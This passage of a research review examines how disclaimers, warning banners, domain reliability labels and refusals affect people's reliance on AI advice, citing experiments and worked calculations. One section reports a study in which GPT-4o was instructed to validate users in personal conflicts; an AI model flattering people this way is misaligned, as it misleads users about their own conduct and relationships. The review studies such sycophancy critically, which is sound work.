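A fixed disclaimer appears equally often on right and wrong answers, so the first bracket in the previous section's formula is zero. Any gain in selectivity must therefore come from people checking the advice. An LSAT question contains everything a reader needs to do that, so a reminder to verify the advice can lead someone back to the passage. When people estimate the number of beans in a jar, they cannot count the ones hidden in the middle. In that task, the disclaimer reduced the share of people who moved more than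 halfway toward the advice by 6 percentage points when the advice was right and 8 points when it was wrong, and both drops could be due to chance.

The researchers attribute the results to effort. They suggest that the disclaimer added just enough friction to interrupt the habit of accepting advice, while using the implicit answer could take more work than the advice was worth. For the jars, many people didn't finish the calculation. When the advice would have improved their estimate, only 45% moved more than halfway toward it, compared with 80% in the control group.

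On the LSAT questions, participants' confidence rose more when they accepted bad advice or rejected good advice than when they judged the advice correctly. Among people who switched to the AI's answer, only the disclaimer group gained less confidence when that answer was wrong. Highlighting lowered people's ratings of how accurate and helpful the advice was but did little to improve their decisions.

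Each participant saw the disclaimer only four times, in a session of about ten minutes. Bo, Wan and Anderson warn that people may learn to ignore it with longer use. Participants also had to think about each question before they saw any advice, which probably made the advice easier to check than it is for someone who goes straight to a chatbot.

### A disclaimer and a statement of scope in the classroom

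Students with a real assignment to finish may take more care than paid participants. *Disclosures & Disclaimers* (Bo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of 199 students in a Canadian university course on databases. Nearly all used a GPT-4 chatbot tutor. They answered the first question alone and could then revise their answer with the tutor's help. For some students, the tutor's replies included a reminder to check the information.

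The tutor did poorly on this question. On average, students' scores fell by 0.10 out of 1 when they revised their answers, while their confidence rose by almost a point on a seven-point scale. Scores fell by 0.05 among students who saw the disclaimer and by 0.14 among those who didn't.

Bo and colleagues conclude that disclaimers can make learners less susceptible to bad advice, but the difference they found comes from a single question and falls just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.06). Students who saw the disclaimer also changed slightly fewer parts of their answers (1.04 on average, against 1.26), but this could be chance too. They did write longer messages to the tutor (26 words on average, against 22), perhaps because the disclaimer prompted them to explain themselves more carefully.

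The experiment can't show whether the disclaimer made students selective. Most of the tutor's help was poor, so a warning that made them ignore the tutor completely would also have protected their marks.

The same experiment included something a little closer to a domain notice. Before opening the tutor, some students read a summary of its purpose and the topics it would not discuss, others read its full instructions, and the rest read an unrelated text. Neither description measurably changed students' marks, but both affected what students expected. Ratings of how helpful the tutor would be rose by 0.36 points among students who had read either description, compared with 0.03 among the others. After students had used the tutor, the ratings fell by 1.28 points among those who had read a description and by 0.83 among the others.

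A statement of scope can create false confidence. Students who read that an AI tutor is there to help with their database course may reasonably assume that somebody has checked its answers about databases. A domain notice needs to list the subjects on which somebody has tested the system, since a list of intended uses doesn't show where the system is reliable.

Students asked for this kind of information, including statistics on the tutor's accuracy, a list of the course material it handled well, and a confidence percentage for each answer. Many would have preferred a guarantee of reliability, or at least citations, over having to check everything themselves.

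### Warning labels on a flattering chatbot

These disclaimers concerned factual errors, but a chatbot can also mislead people by flattering them, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a warning protects people from it.

Their 2,610 participants each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified. One group saw no label. The others saw one of three banners above the chat throughout the conversation:

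- a statement that the chatbot was AI and not human
- a warning that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong"
- the same warning, with a statement that this has harmed people's relationships and well-being

Participants then rated the chatbot and reported how far they thought they had been in the right and whether they intended to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The table shows the difference between each banner and no label, in standard deviations.

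| Outcome | AI only | Sycophancy | Sycophancy and its harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral trust in the chatbot | Less than 0.08 either way | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | Less than 0.08 either way | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | Less than 0.08 either way | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | Less than 0.08 either way | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that they had been right | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
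| Intention to repair the relationship | +0.03 | +0.06 | −0.01 |

The two sycophancy warnings reliably lowered people's opinion of the chatbot, but no banner reliably changed how they judged their own behavior or what they intended to do about the conflict. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that labels change how people see a sycophantic system without protecting them from its influence, and may give them a false sense of security.

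These results are poor evidence that people's belief that they had been right responds differently from their trust in the chatbot's performance. The effects on trust (both −0.11) just reached statistical significance and the effects on the belief (−0.08 and −0.09) didn't, but the effects on the belief were only slightly smaller. The researchers had decided in advance that 0.15 was the smallest effect worth caring about, and their results for the belief are compatible with reductions of up to 0.19 and 0.20, so they don't rule out a small benefit.

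The result for repairing the relationship is clearer, at least for the most severe warning, where the data are compatible with an improvement of at most 0.09. None of the banners had much effect, even on opinion.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may influence people through their feelings. The warnings didn't measurably change how understood, validated and cared for people felt, and the researchers cite earlier work in which flattery affected people's behavior even when they recognised it as insincere. People may also accept that a chatbot misleads others without believing it misleads them.

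### Warnings about a biased diagnostic aid

Warnings had larger effects in some experiments on medical images. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, asked people to imagine that they were doctors looking for an invented disease. Participants sorted tissue samples by whether they had more dark or light cells. A simulated AI recommended answers for 60 samples, and participants then sorted another 25 without it.

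The AI was wrong on 10 of the 60 samples. All 10 had the same 60% to 40% majority of one colour, so participants could pick up the AI's bias and repeat it later. The table shows how often participants misclassified this type of sample in each of the three experiments.

| Experiment and information | Errors with the AI on | Errors after it was off |
|---|---|---|
| 1, no information on accuracy | 29% | 19% |
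| 1, "80% of recommendations are correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1, "20% of recommendations are wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 2, no warning | 30% | 28% |
| 2, general warning of errors and bias | 17% | 14% |
| 3, no warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3, general warning of errors and bias | 32% | 15% |
| 3, general warning but no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

In the first experiment, with 175 students, those told the AI was "20% wrong" made reliably fewer errors than those given no information, but only in the second half of the AI-assisted phase. Vicente and Matute advise designers to emphasise the error rate rather than the accuracy. The error-rate wording did better in their data, but the difference could be due to chance.

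The second experiment gives the best evidence that a simple warning works. Its 198 participants read either that AI can help to reduce human error, or the same sentence followed by a reminder that AI systems are fallible and can be biased. The reminder reduced errors over the whole task (p = 0.005).

The third experiment repeated this with 243 people and found a much smaller effect. While the AI was on, the warning made almost no difference. After it was turned off, warned participants made fewer errors than unwarned ones (15% against 24%), but the difference was not statistically reliable. Vicente and Matute still conclude that the warning gave some protection, because the warned group did not differ measurably from people who had never seen the AI's advice, while the unwarned group did. This argument is indirect, and the direct comparison between warned and unwarned participants is inconclusive.

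The warnings didn't seem to make participants distrust all of the AI's advice, since they made similar numbers of errors on the other samples with and without warnings. But people could sort most of those samples correctly on their own, so ignoring the AI would have added few errors. Its advice noticeably helped with one type of sample, which people without AI misclassified 13% of the time. With the AI's advice, unwarned participants misclassified 3% of these and warned participants 5%, so the warned group kept most of the benefit.

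Differences between the two tasks may explain why the warning sometimes helped here and the sycophancy labels did so little. Participants could check the AI's recommendation by looking at the sample, and a wrong recommendation contradicted their own observation. The warning gave them a reason to trust what they saw. A flattering chatbot agrees with the user, so she sees no contradiction, and nothing on the screen can show her who was in the right. She would also have to accept an unwelcome conclusion about herself, whereas participants judging the colour of cells had no personal stake in the answer.

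The contrast between the studies is also smaller than their titles suggest. In the third tissue experiment, the warning lowered errors by about 0.08 standard deviations while the AI was on, similar in size to the effect of the sycophancy labels on people's belief that they had been right. In the second, the same warning on almost the same task had an effect of nearly 0.4. Vicente and Matute also cite work by Vered and colleagues in which people kept following an AI's wrong advice after reading about its limitations.

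### Alerts for unusual cases

The disclaimers and banners in these experiments stayed the same from answer to answer. Very few studies test warnings that appear only where a system is weak. Cabrera and colleagues tested behavior descriptions that did this, appearing on 10 of 30 cases, but they described weaknesses that somebody had already measured. An alert about an untested question has to work without such a measurement.

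People may well need warnings, because they don't necessarily become more careful when a system handles unfamiliar cases. A difference between a system's training data and the cases it handles in use, called a *distribution shift*, often makes the system less accurate. According to *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022), only a few experiments had studied how these shifts affect people who work with AI.

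According to *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, Chiang and Yin's *You'd Better Stop!* (2021) found that people relied on a model more when cases were unlike its training data, even though the model was worse at them. This may be because unusual cases are harder for people too, so they feel a greater need for help when the system is less able to provide it.

In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021), Liu, Lai and Tan had people work with an AI to predict whether defendants would reoffend and what people's professions were. They found a clear difference between cases that resembled the AI's training data and cases that didn't, and suggested that a person and an AI together are more likely to outperform either alone on the latter.

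A less accurate AI leaves more for people to correct. If it is right on 95 of 100 familiar cases, a person who corrects every error can add only 5 right answers, compared with 35 if it is right on 65 of 100 unfamiliar cases. But people can correct the AI's errors only if they recognise them, and Chiang and Yin's result suggests that they may instead accept more of them.

*Warnings and Endorsements*, by DosSantos DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues, is the closest test of an alert. Participants could adjust an AI's predictions, some of which were for cases unlike its training data. The ideal adjustment was larger for these cases, and the researchers expected people's adjustments to differ too little between the two types of case.

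Suppose an AI predicts how long deliveries will take, and its estimates are 1 day too short for ordinary deliveries and 9 days too short for unusual ones. A person who sees only one type can learn the right correction, but a person who sees an even mixture and adds 5 days to every estimate will be off by 4 days each time. Trusting an assistant at 77.5% for both code and law is the same mistake, because it applies one average to two different cases.

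In the first experiment, participants who saw a mixture of ordinary and unusual cases ended up 143% to 176% further from the best possible prediction than those who saw only one kind. In the second, a warning on unusual cases reduced the distance from the best prediction by an average of 35%, an "endorsement" on ordinary cases reduced it by 28%, and the two together reduced it by 49%.

If people were 10 units from the best prediction when they saw only one type of case, they would be 24 to 28 units away with a mixture of types, and 12 to 14 with a mixture and both messages. These figures are only a rough guide because they apply the reduction from one experiment to the results of another. In a third experiment, the messages were also effective for cases only slightly outside the range of the training data.

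*Warnings and Endorsements* is the best evidence that people can use a warning selectively, because its messages helped participants treat the two types of case differently. However, it did not test a chatbot, and its task differed in ways that matter. Participants could adjust a number by degrees, whereas a tenant can't slightly correct a legal deadline. The study measured distance from the best prediction, so its percentages don't show how many right and wrong answers people would accept. Designers can also check whether a number lies outside the range of the training data, but it is much less clear what makes a question about tenancy law unusual.

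An alert may be more useful if it explains what is unusual. *Exploring How Anomalous Model Input and Output Alerts Affect Decision-Making in Healthcare* (2022) describes a detailed alert for people who read chest X-rays with an AI. The alert shows them typical training images with and without pneumonia to compare with the X-ray they are reading. A legal assistant could similarly state that its test questions about deposits did not include homes that changed owners during the tenancy. A user with such a case would then know which point to check first.

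The alert would also have to stand out from everything else on the screen. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) raises the possibility that people who see more of a model's inner workings are less likely to notice when the apartment they are valuing is unusual, because they have more information to take in.

### Refusals and referrals

When a system refuses to answer, users can't over-rely on its answer, but they also lose answers that would have been right. Whether they are better off depends on what they do next.

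Suppose 30 of the 100 legal questions from the first section are unlike any in the assistant's tests. The assistant gets 10 of these right, and 50 of the other 70. The layperson follows 90% of its answers and answers the remaining questions herself, getting 40% of those right, so she ends with 58 correct answers. The table shows what happens if the assistant refuses to answer the 30 unusual questions.

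| Response to the 30 unusual questions | Wrong answers accepted from the assistant | Right answers accepted from the assistant | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers them as usual | 36 | 54 | 58 |
| Refuses, and she answers them herself | 18 | 45 | 59.8 |
| Refers her to an adviser who is right 80% of the time | 18 | 45 | 71.8 |

Write *r* for the accuracy of whatever replaces the assistant and *a*ᵤ for the assistant's accuracy on the unusual questions. As before, *h* is the user's own accuracy and *f* the share of answers she follows. The average gain from each refusal is

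$$r - \left(f a_u + (1 - f)h\right)$$

If she must answer alone, *r* equals *h*, and the expression becomes *f*(*h* − *a*ᵤ). A refusal without a referral then helps only if she is more accurate than the assistant on those questions. The layperson gains a little because she is right 40% of the time and the assistant is right 33% of the time. Someone who is right only 25% of the time would lose about two correct answers over the 30 questions.

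*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) studies a related division of labor in fact-checking. In the best policy it identifies, the AI decides the cases it is confident about and passes the uncertain ones to people, who can still see its prediction. Most of the benefit came from choosing which cases to automate, and showing people the AI's predictions added almost nothing.

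Part of the reason is that people gave too little weight to the AI's confident predictions, mainly because they overestimated the accuracy of their own information. A system that decides the confident cases itself and passes only the uncertain ones to people avoids this underreliance, because nobody can override its confident decisions. But few users would want a general assistant to settle their legal questions without their consent. The policy also selects cases by the AI's own confidence, so the AI would still decide an unusual question when its answer was confident but wrong.

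## How do warnings affect trust in answers that carry none?

In experiments with news headlines, warnings on some false headlines made people believe the other headlines slightly more, while general warnings about false news made people believe true headlines slightly less. An assistant that puts warnings on some of its answers could produce either effect, but there is little direct evidence from studies of AI advice.

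Suppose the assistant adds a warning to its answer about the woman's deposit but not to its next answer, about whether she can sublet her flat. She may conclude that somebody has checked the advice on subletting, or she may start to doubt everything the assistant tells her, including the code it writes.

### Headlines without a warning gain credibility

In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) asked 5,271 Americans to rate the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false political headlines, laid out like Facebook posts. Some participants saw no warnings. The others saw the tag "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" on six of the false headlines.

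The tag lowered the average rating of false headlines from 0.220 to 0.187 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the average rating of untagged false headlines rose to 0.229, and that of true headlines rose from 0.530 to 0.542. This increased belief in untagged items is called the *implied truth effect*. The effect was tiny here but statistically reliable, and many participants may not have noticed the tag.

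A second experiment used a much more obvious warning, "FALSE" stamped in red across a headline's picture. The 1,568 participants, all willing to share political content online, saw 16 false and 16 true headlines and chose which they would consider sharing. One group saw no stamps, and another saw "FALSE" on 12 of the false headlines. A third group saw the same "FALSE" stamps and also "TRUE" on 12 of the true headlines.

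| Headlines that people would consider sharing | No stamps | "FALSE" stamps only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, with a stamp | – | 16% | 14% |
| False, without a stamp | 30% | 36% | 27% |
| True, without a stamp | 41% | 45% | 35% |
| True, with a stamp | – | – | 46% |

When the only stamps were "FALSE", people became more willing to share false headlines that had no stamp. Adding "TRUE" stamps reversed this effect. Afterwards, 38% of the group with only "FALSE" stamps thought that unstamped headlines had been checked and found true, compared with 16% of the group with both stamps. Some people made this mistake even though the researchers had explained at the start that unchecked headlines would have no stamp.

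### When it is reasonable to trust an unmarked answer

Trusting unmarked items more isn't always a mistake. Pennycook and colleagues show this with a model of rational belief, which is easiest to follow if fact-checkers never make errors. Write *p* for the share of headlines a reader expects to be true and *c* for the chance that a false headline gets a stamp. Then

$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{no stamp}) = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)(1-c)}$$

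With *p* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.75, as in the experiment, the result is 80%, which is exactly correct because 16 of the 20 unstamped headlines were true. Readers had good reason to trust unstamped headlines more on average, but this also raised trust in the four false ones. If checkers also stamp true headlines at the same rate, the numerator becomes *p*(1 − *c*), the (1 − *c*) cancels and belief stays at *p*.

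The same reasoning applies to the assistant that expresses doubt on 30 of its 40 wrong legal answers and 15 of its 60 right ones. Of the 55 answers where it expresses no doubt, 45 (82%) are right, compared with 60% of all its legal answers. Users should therefore rely more on those 55, and doing so is a mistake only if they treat the answers as verified, since 10 are wrong.

Warnings for whole domains create a more serious problem, because users can't tell a domain that passed its tests from one that was never tested. Suppose a developer tests the assistant on code and tenancy law, and adds a warning only to tenancy law, where it did badly. Medical answers then carry no warning, just like code answers, even though nobody has tested the assistant on medicine.

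Marking the domains where the assistant has done well would remove this ambiguity, as the "TRUE" stamps did, but it might also make people reject good answers in untested domains. In the experiment, willingness to share unstamped true headlines fell from 41% to 35% when both stamps were in use.

If only a few errors carry a warning, the harm from the others can outweigh the benefit. Write *w* for the drop in belief in a marked error and *i* for the rise in belief in an unmarked one. Average belief in errors falls only if the share of errors with a warning is greater than

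$$\frac{i}{w + i}$$

In the first headline experiment, *w* was 0.033 and *i* was 0.009, so the threshold is about 21%. The sharing figures from the second experiment give a threshold of 32%. Pennycook and colleagues put the threshold at about a third, and note that the effect may be smaller when people believe most headlines go unchecked.

### General warnings lower belief in true news

Clayton, Blair and colleagues (2021), in *Real Solutions for Fake News*, compared tags on particular headlines with a general warning. The 2,561 Americans in their main groups rated the accuracy of three true and six false headlines from 1 to 4. Some first read the general warning about misleading articles, which included tips for spotting them. Some saw "Disputed" or "Rated false" tags on four of the false headlines. The table shows how ratings differed from those of people who saw neither a warning nor a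 tag.

| | False headlines with a tag | False headlines without a tag | True headlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| General warning only | – | −0.08 | −0.12 |
| "Disputed" tags only | −0.24 | +0.02 (could be chance) | +0.06 (could be chance) |
| "Rated false" tags only | −0.34 | +0.04 (could be chance) | +0.03 (could be chance) |

The general warning reduced belief in true headlines at least as much as in false ones. The tags had larger effects on the headlines that carried them and no detectable effect on the rest. This doesn't contradict the implied truth effect. Belief in the untagged headlines rose by 0.02 and 0.04, close to the 0.03 that Pennycook and Rand reported in an earlier version of their work, and Clayton and colleagues point out that their experiment was too small to detect an effect of that size.

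Among people who also saw "Rated false" tags, the general warning hardly changed belief in true headlines. Specific tags may direct people's suspicion towards particular items, but the evidence for this is weak because the corresponding result for "Disputed" tags could be due to chance.

*Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) found a similar drawback in a larger study. The 6,127 participants in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong each saw two Facebook posts and then rated the accuracy of true and false claims. The posts contained fact-checks, tips for judging news, or news coverage of misinformation, with two versions of each. A control group saw none of these. The table shows the effects in the United States, in points on the rating scale.

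| Posts | Belief in false claims | Belief in true claims |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-check that emphasised who made the claim | −0.35 | −0.11 |
| Fact-check that emphasised the claim itself | −0.37 | No reliable change |
| Tips for spotting fake news | −0.14 | No reliable change |
| Tips for spotting bias | No reliable change | −0.10 |
| Coverage noting that misinformation is not widespread | −0.27 | −0.13 |
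| Coverage without that context | −0.14 | −0.13 |

The differences between versions of the fact-check are unlikely to show how best to word one. In Poland, the version that emphasised the claim itself reduced belief in true claims, while the one that emphasised the claim's source did not. But in Hong Kong, none of the effects was statistically reliable.

Hoes and colleagues also measured how well people told true claims from false ones. Only the two fact-checks improved this ability, and only in the United States. In Poland, coverage without context made it worse.

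They argue that even a small rise in scepticism can be harmful because people see far more true news than false news. The same applies in domains where an assistant is usually right. Suppose a warning reduces the share of answers that people follow from 90% to 80%, for right and wrong answers alike. Over 100 legal questions, they follow 4 fewer wrong answers and 6 fewer right ones. Over 100 coding questions, they follow 0.5 fewer wrong answers and 9.5 fewer right ones, so they lose 19 right answers for every error they avoid.

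### Warnings about hallucinations

A *hallucination* is a false statement by a language model that sounds plausible. *Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether warning people about hallucinations makes them doubt correct answers too. Each of the 419 American participants read 18 general-knowledge questions with answers from GPT-3.5. Six answers were genuine, six contained a subtle fabrication and six an obvious one. For about half the participants, every answer carried the warning that responses "may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts".

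| Average accuracy rating (1 to 5) | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine answers | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| Subtle fabrications | 3.29 | 3.13 |
| Obvious fabrications | 2.56 | 2.30 |

The warning lowered ratings of both kinds of fabrication but did not detectably lower ratings of genuine answers. This null result is fairly informative, because a rough calculation from the published statistics puts the effect on genuine answers between a fall of 0.08 points and a rise of 0.12. Even that fall, as a share of the rating scale, would be only about half the drop that Clayton and colleagues found for true headlines.

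The warning was the same on every answer, so participants must have picked out the fabrications by their content. They may have managed this because the researchers had asked the model to invent details, some of them absurd. Even so, warned participants recognised only 32% of the subtle fabrications as inaccurate, compared with 25% without a warning. They were also just as likely to "like" or share fabricated answers.

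This fits the logic-question experiment by Bo, Wan and Anderson, in which a disclaimer didn't measurably reduce acceptance of correct advice. But neither experiment tested the implied truth effect, because warned participants never saw an answer without a warning.

A later experiment, *Enhancing Critical Thinking with AI* (2025), came closer to measuring reliance. Participants answered quiz questions using a system that looks up documents before it replies. They saw no warning, a standard warning or one tailored to the problem. The table shows the share of questions they answered correctly.

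| | AI answer without hallucinations | Low-level hallucination | High-level hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 100% | 64% | 56% |
| Standard warning | 97% | 81% | 69% |
| Tailored warning | 100% | 89% | 81% |

Neither warning did much harm when the AI was right, and the tailored warning gave the best results when the AI was wrong. The statistical test compares all three groups together (p = 0.006), so it doesn't establish that tailored warnings work better than standard ones. The results also don't separate answers with a warning from those without one.

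Helping people check answers may lower their trust in wrong answers without lowering their trust in correct ones. In *Catch Me if You Search* (2025), Nahar, Lee and colleagues gave some of their 560 participants web search results beside a model's answers and let others run their own searches. Both groups rated hallucinations as less accurate than participants without search did. Those who ran their own searches also rated correct answers as more accurate, even though both groups thought less of the model overall.

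People also describe their own trust as selective in interviews and surveys. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025), a qualitative study of 192 people, reports that hallucinations did not lead to blanket mistrust. Participants' trust depended on the stakes and on what they knew about the subject. This evidence is weaker than the experiments because people's accounts of their reliance match their behaviour only moderately.

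### Why people may ignore frequent warnings

The effects of a single warning can fade quickly. When Hoes and colleagues surveyed their American participants again after a week, the changes in belief had disappeared for both true and false claims. An assistant would probably have to repeat its warnings, which has drawbacks too.

In the *cry-wolf effect*, familiar from alarms in automated systems, people who have had many false alarms respond less to the next one, even when it is real. People can also stop noticing a repeated message, which is called *habituation* or alert fatigue. This can happen even if every warning is justified, so making warnings more accurate does not necessarily prevent it.

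False alarms are hard to avoid in a domain where the system is usually right. Suppose the assistant marks 75% of its wrong answers and 25% of its right ones, in both code and law:

| Out of 400 questions in each domain | Code (95% right) | Law (60% right) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers with a warning | 15 of 20 | 120 of 160 |
| Right answers with a warning | 95 of 380 | 60 of 240 |
| Share of warnings on wrong answers | 14% | 67% |

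The warnings separate right answers from wrong ones equally well in both domains, but 86% of the coding answers they mark are right. A beginner who can't check a marked coding answer would therefore usually do well to follow it anyway. For half the coding warnings to be justified, the assistant could mark only 15 of its 380 right coding answers, or 4% instead of 25%. A fixed disclaimer is a false alarm even more often, because 95% of the coding answers it appears under are right.

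Differences in feedback between domains could also undermine warnings where people need them most. The woman with the spreadsheet gets quick feedback on code but little or none on law, so she learns about the warnings mostly from code, where they are usually wrong. If she learns to ignore them there and carries the habit over, she will ignore them in law too. This is only a prediction, but it gives designers a reason to warn less readily in domains where the AI is strong.

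### How far headlines and alarms resemble advice from an assistant

The logic of the implied truth effect applies beyond news, because whenever some errors are marked, the lack of a mark becomes evidence that a statement is correct. People also interpret labels by comparison in other settings. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), Jakesch and colleagues presented identical Airbnb profiles as written by a person or an AI, and the AI label lowered trust only when participants believed they were seeing a mixture of both.

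The effect may differ in size for an AI assistant's answers. Headlines come from many publishers, and an independent fact-checker judges them. An assistant's answers all come from one source, so a warning on one may suggest that the others are also unreliable, or that the assistant flags its mistakes and can be trusted when it gives no warning. People also often have political opinions about a headline before they read it, whereas a tenant asks an assistant about her deposit because she doesn't know the answer.

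Experiments with AI advice have had mixed results. Cabrera and colleagues' participants seemed to rely more on the AI in unmarked cases. But in Kim and colleagues' medical experiment, first-person hedges on some answers also made people accept fewer of the wrong answers that had no hedge. Both results come from small groups, so they don't show which effect is stronger.

Alarms are a better guide to the effects of months of use, because operators encounter the same signal repeatedly. But operators often learn within minutes whether an alarm was real, and alarms usually interrupt their work, while a line of grey text under an answer is easy to overlook from the start. Habituation may therefore threaten an assistant's warnings more than the cry-wolf effect does, except in domains such as programming where feedback is quick.

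### What a trial must measure

A trial has to measure how often people follow each of four kinds of answer, and compare those rates with the rates for the same answers in a group that sees no warnings.

| | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| With a warning | A fall is the cost of the warning | A fall is the intended benefit |
| Without a warning | A fall means that distrust has spread | A rise is an implied truth effect |

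Average reliance across all answers could hide both side effects, because a rise in reliance on unmarked answers can cancel out a fall in reliance on marked ones.

Researchers also need to rotate which errors carry a warning, as Pennycook and colleagues did. If the errors without warnings are just the ones a real detector misses, people may accept them more often because they are more convincing, whether or not other answers carry warnings. Another group of participants could see marks on answers from well-tested domains, to test whether the marks remove the implied truth effect and what harm they do in untested domains.

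The trial must be large because few errors go unmarked when warnings work well. Each group would need to make roughly 900 decisions about unmarked wrong answers to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 36%, as in the sharing experiment. If each person sees four such answers, that means at least 225 people per group, and more in practice because decisions by the same person tend to be similar.

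The study must also last long enough for people to get used to the warnings. Participants would use one assistant for several weeks, in a strong domain and a weak one, with the feedback they would normally get in each. Researchers could then compare the four rates in the first week with those in the last. If people follow marked wrong answers more often by the end, the warnings have become less effective. Researchers could help find out why by showing the same warning in a new colour or position. If people start responding again, they had probably stopped noticing it. If they still ignore it, they may have learned to do so from false alarms.

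## Can a reliability label for each domain be accurate?

A developer can give an accurate reliability figure for a narrow kind of question with checkable answers, provided the figure applies to one version of a system and to questions like those in the test. A single figure for a domain as broad as law can be correct on average and still mislead many readers. When competent people disagree about what to advise, there may be no correct answer against which to measure accuracy.

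Most of the experiments described so far avoided these problems because the researchers scripted the AI's answers or chose questions whose answers they knew. When Cabrera and colleagues told participants that a model was right on 20% of certain reviews, the figure was accurate because they had set the model's accuracy themselves. Anyone who wants to put "right on 60% of legal questions" under a real assistant's answers has to measure how often it is right.

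### What a real label needs

The developer first has to decide what each domain includes. Scottish tenancy law and Japanese patent law are both law, but an assistant's training data may cover one much better than the other. Narrower domains reduce this problem but require more testing. Fifty domains with 1,000 test questions each would require 50,000 graded answers.

The system then has to assign each question to a domain, and many questions belong to more than one. Suppose the woman with the spreadsheet asks for a program that deletes customers' records as soon as the law allows. The program may run perfectly but keep the records for the wrong number of years, and a label for coding would not cover that legal mistake.

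Assigning a few questions to the wrong domain barely changes a domain's overall accuracy. Suppose users ask 900 coding questions and 100 legal ones, and the assistant gets 95% and 60% of them right. If the system mistakes 10 of the legal questions for coding questions, the 910 answers with the coding label are still right 94.6% of the time. A label of 95% is therefore almost exactly correct overall, but 35 points too high for those 10 legal questions.

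The questions used to test a model's reliability in a domain should resemble what users ask in subject, wording and difficulty. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5-mini got about 20% of questions right in one collection of factual questions and nearly 60% in another. A developer could honestly use either figure as a label for general knowledge. Legal exam questions have another weakness because they contain all the facts needed for an answer, while a tenant asking for advice may not think to mention when she signed the lease.

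Someone also needs an answer key, and mistakes in the key carry over into the label. Write *a* for the assistant's true accuracy, *s* for the share of right answers that the key wrongly rejects and *q* for the share of wrong answers that it wrongly accepts. Then

$$\text{measured accuracy} = a(1 - s) + (1 - a)q$$

With *s* = 10% and *q* = 20%, a domain with a true accuracy of 80% gets a label of 76%, and one with a true accuracy of 30% gets a label of 41%. The true accuracies differ by 50 points, but the labels differ by only 35. An unreliable key makes strong and weak domains look more alike, which makes separate labels less useful.

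Finally, the developer has to repeat the test whenever the system gets a new model, new instructions or a new search tool, or changes in some other way. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the share of tasks leading models passed in one programming test, SWE-Bench Pro, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A label based on the early result would have been 57 percentage points too low for the best model by the end of that period. The test's answer key can also go out of date, for instance when a parliament changes the rules on deposits.

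### How many answers to grade

A test covers only a sample of the questions people might ask, so luck affects the score. If the questions are a random sample, the usual 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where *p* is the measured accuracy and *n* is the number of graded answers. With a measured accuracy of 80%, 100 answers give a margin of about 8 points and 1,000 give about 2.5 points. After the smaller test, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 72% to 88%. Cutting the margin in half takes four times as many answers.

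This takes a long time when experts do the grading. If a lawyer needs 15 minutes to check an answer, 1,000 answers take 250 hours, and the next version of the model needs another 250. Even then, small changes are hard to detect. If the old version scored 80% and the new one scores 77% on a separate sample of 1,000 questions, the drop could be due to chance, because the margin of error for the difference is about 3.6 points. Giving both versions the same questions makes the comparison more precise, but reusing them increases the risk that the questions and answers end up in a model's training data.

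The margin of error covers only the chance variation in which questions were chosen. It doesn't cover errors in the answer key or differences between the test questions and the questions users ask.

### A correct average can hide a weak spot

Suppose a different assistant gets 80% of 1,000 legal test questions right. Three quarters of the questions are common ones, and it gets 95% of those right. The rest are about rare situations, and it gets only 35% of those right. The average is 0.75 × 95% + 0.25 × 35% = 80%, so a label of 80% is correct.

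| Legal questions | Share of test | Accuracy | Error if the label is 80% | Margin if reported separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 75% | 95% | 15 points too low | 1.6 points |
| Rare | 25% | 35% | 45 points too high | 5.9 points |

A layperson who answers 40% of questions correctly on her own should follow the assistant on common questions and ignore it on rare ones. If she relies on the label, she will follow the assistant on both. For example, someone whose landlord sold the flat during the tenancy could read "80%" and accept an answer that is probably wrong.

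Grading the assistant on a million questions would make the 80% figure very precise, but it would still be wrong for both groups. The figure also depends on the mixture of questions. If half of users' questions were about rare situations, the assistant would answer only 65% of all questions correctly.

The developer could publish separate labels for common and rare questions, but someone would have to decide which kind each question is. A tenant may not know that the sale of her flat makes her case unusual, and she can't rely on how difficult her question seems either. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert et al., *Nature*, 2024) compared earlier and later models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on tasks that included addition, anagrams and science questions. The models made more errors on questions that people considered difficult, but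 no level of difficulty was low enough for people to rely on the answers safely. The later models also declined fewer questions and gave more answers that were plausible but wrong.

Those models are several generations old. Newer ones make far fewer mistakes but can still have weak spots that don't show up in an average. The model in *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) was right every time in most test conditions. But when signs of moderate Alzheimer-type disease competed with signs of depression, it got only 4 of 9 cases right. Its average confidence in those nine cases was 73%, only slightly below the 75% to 85% typical elsewhere.

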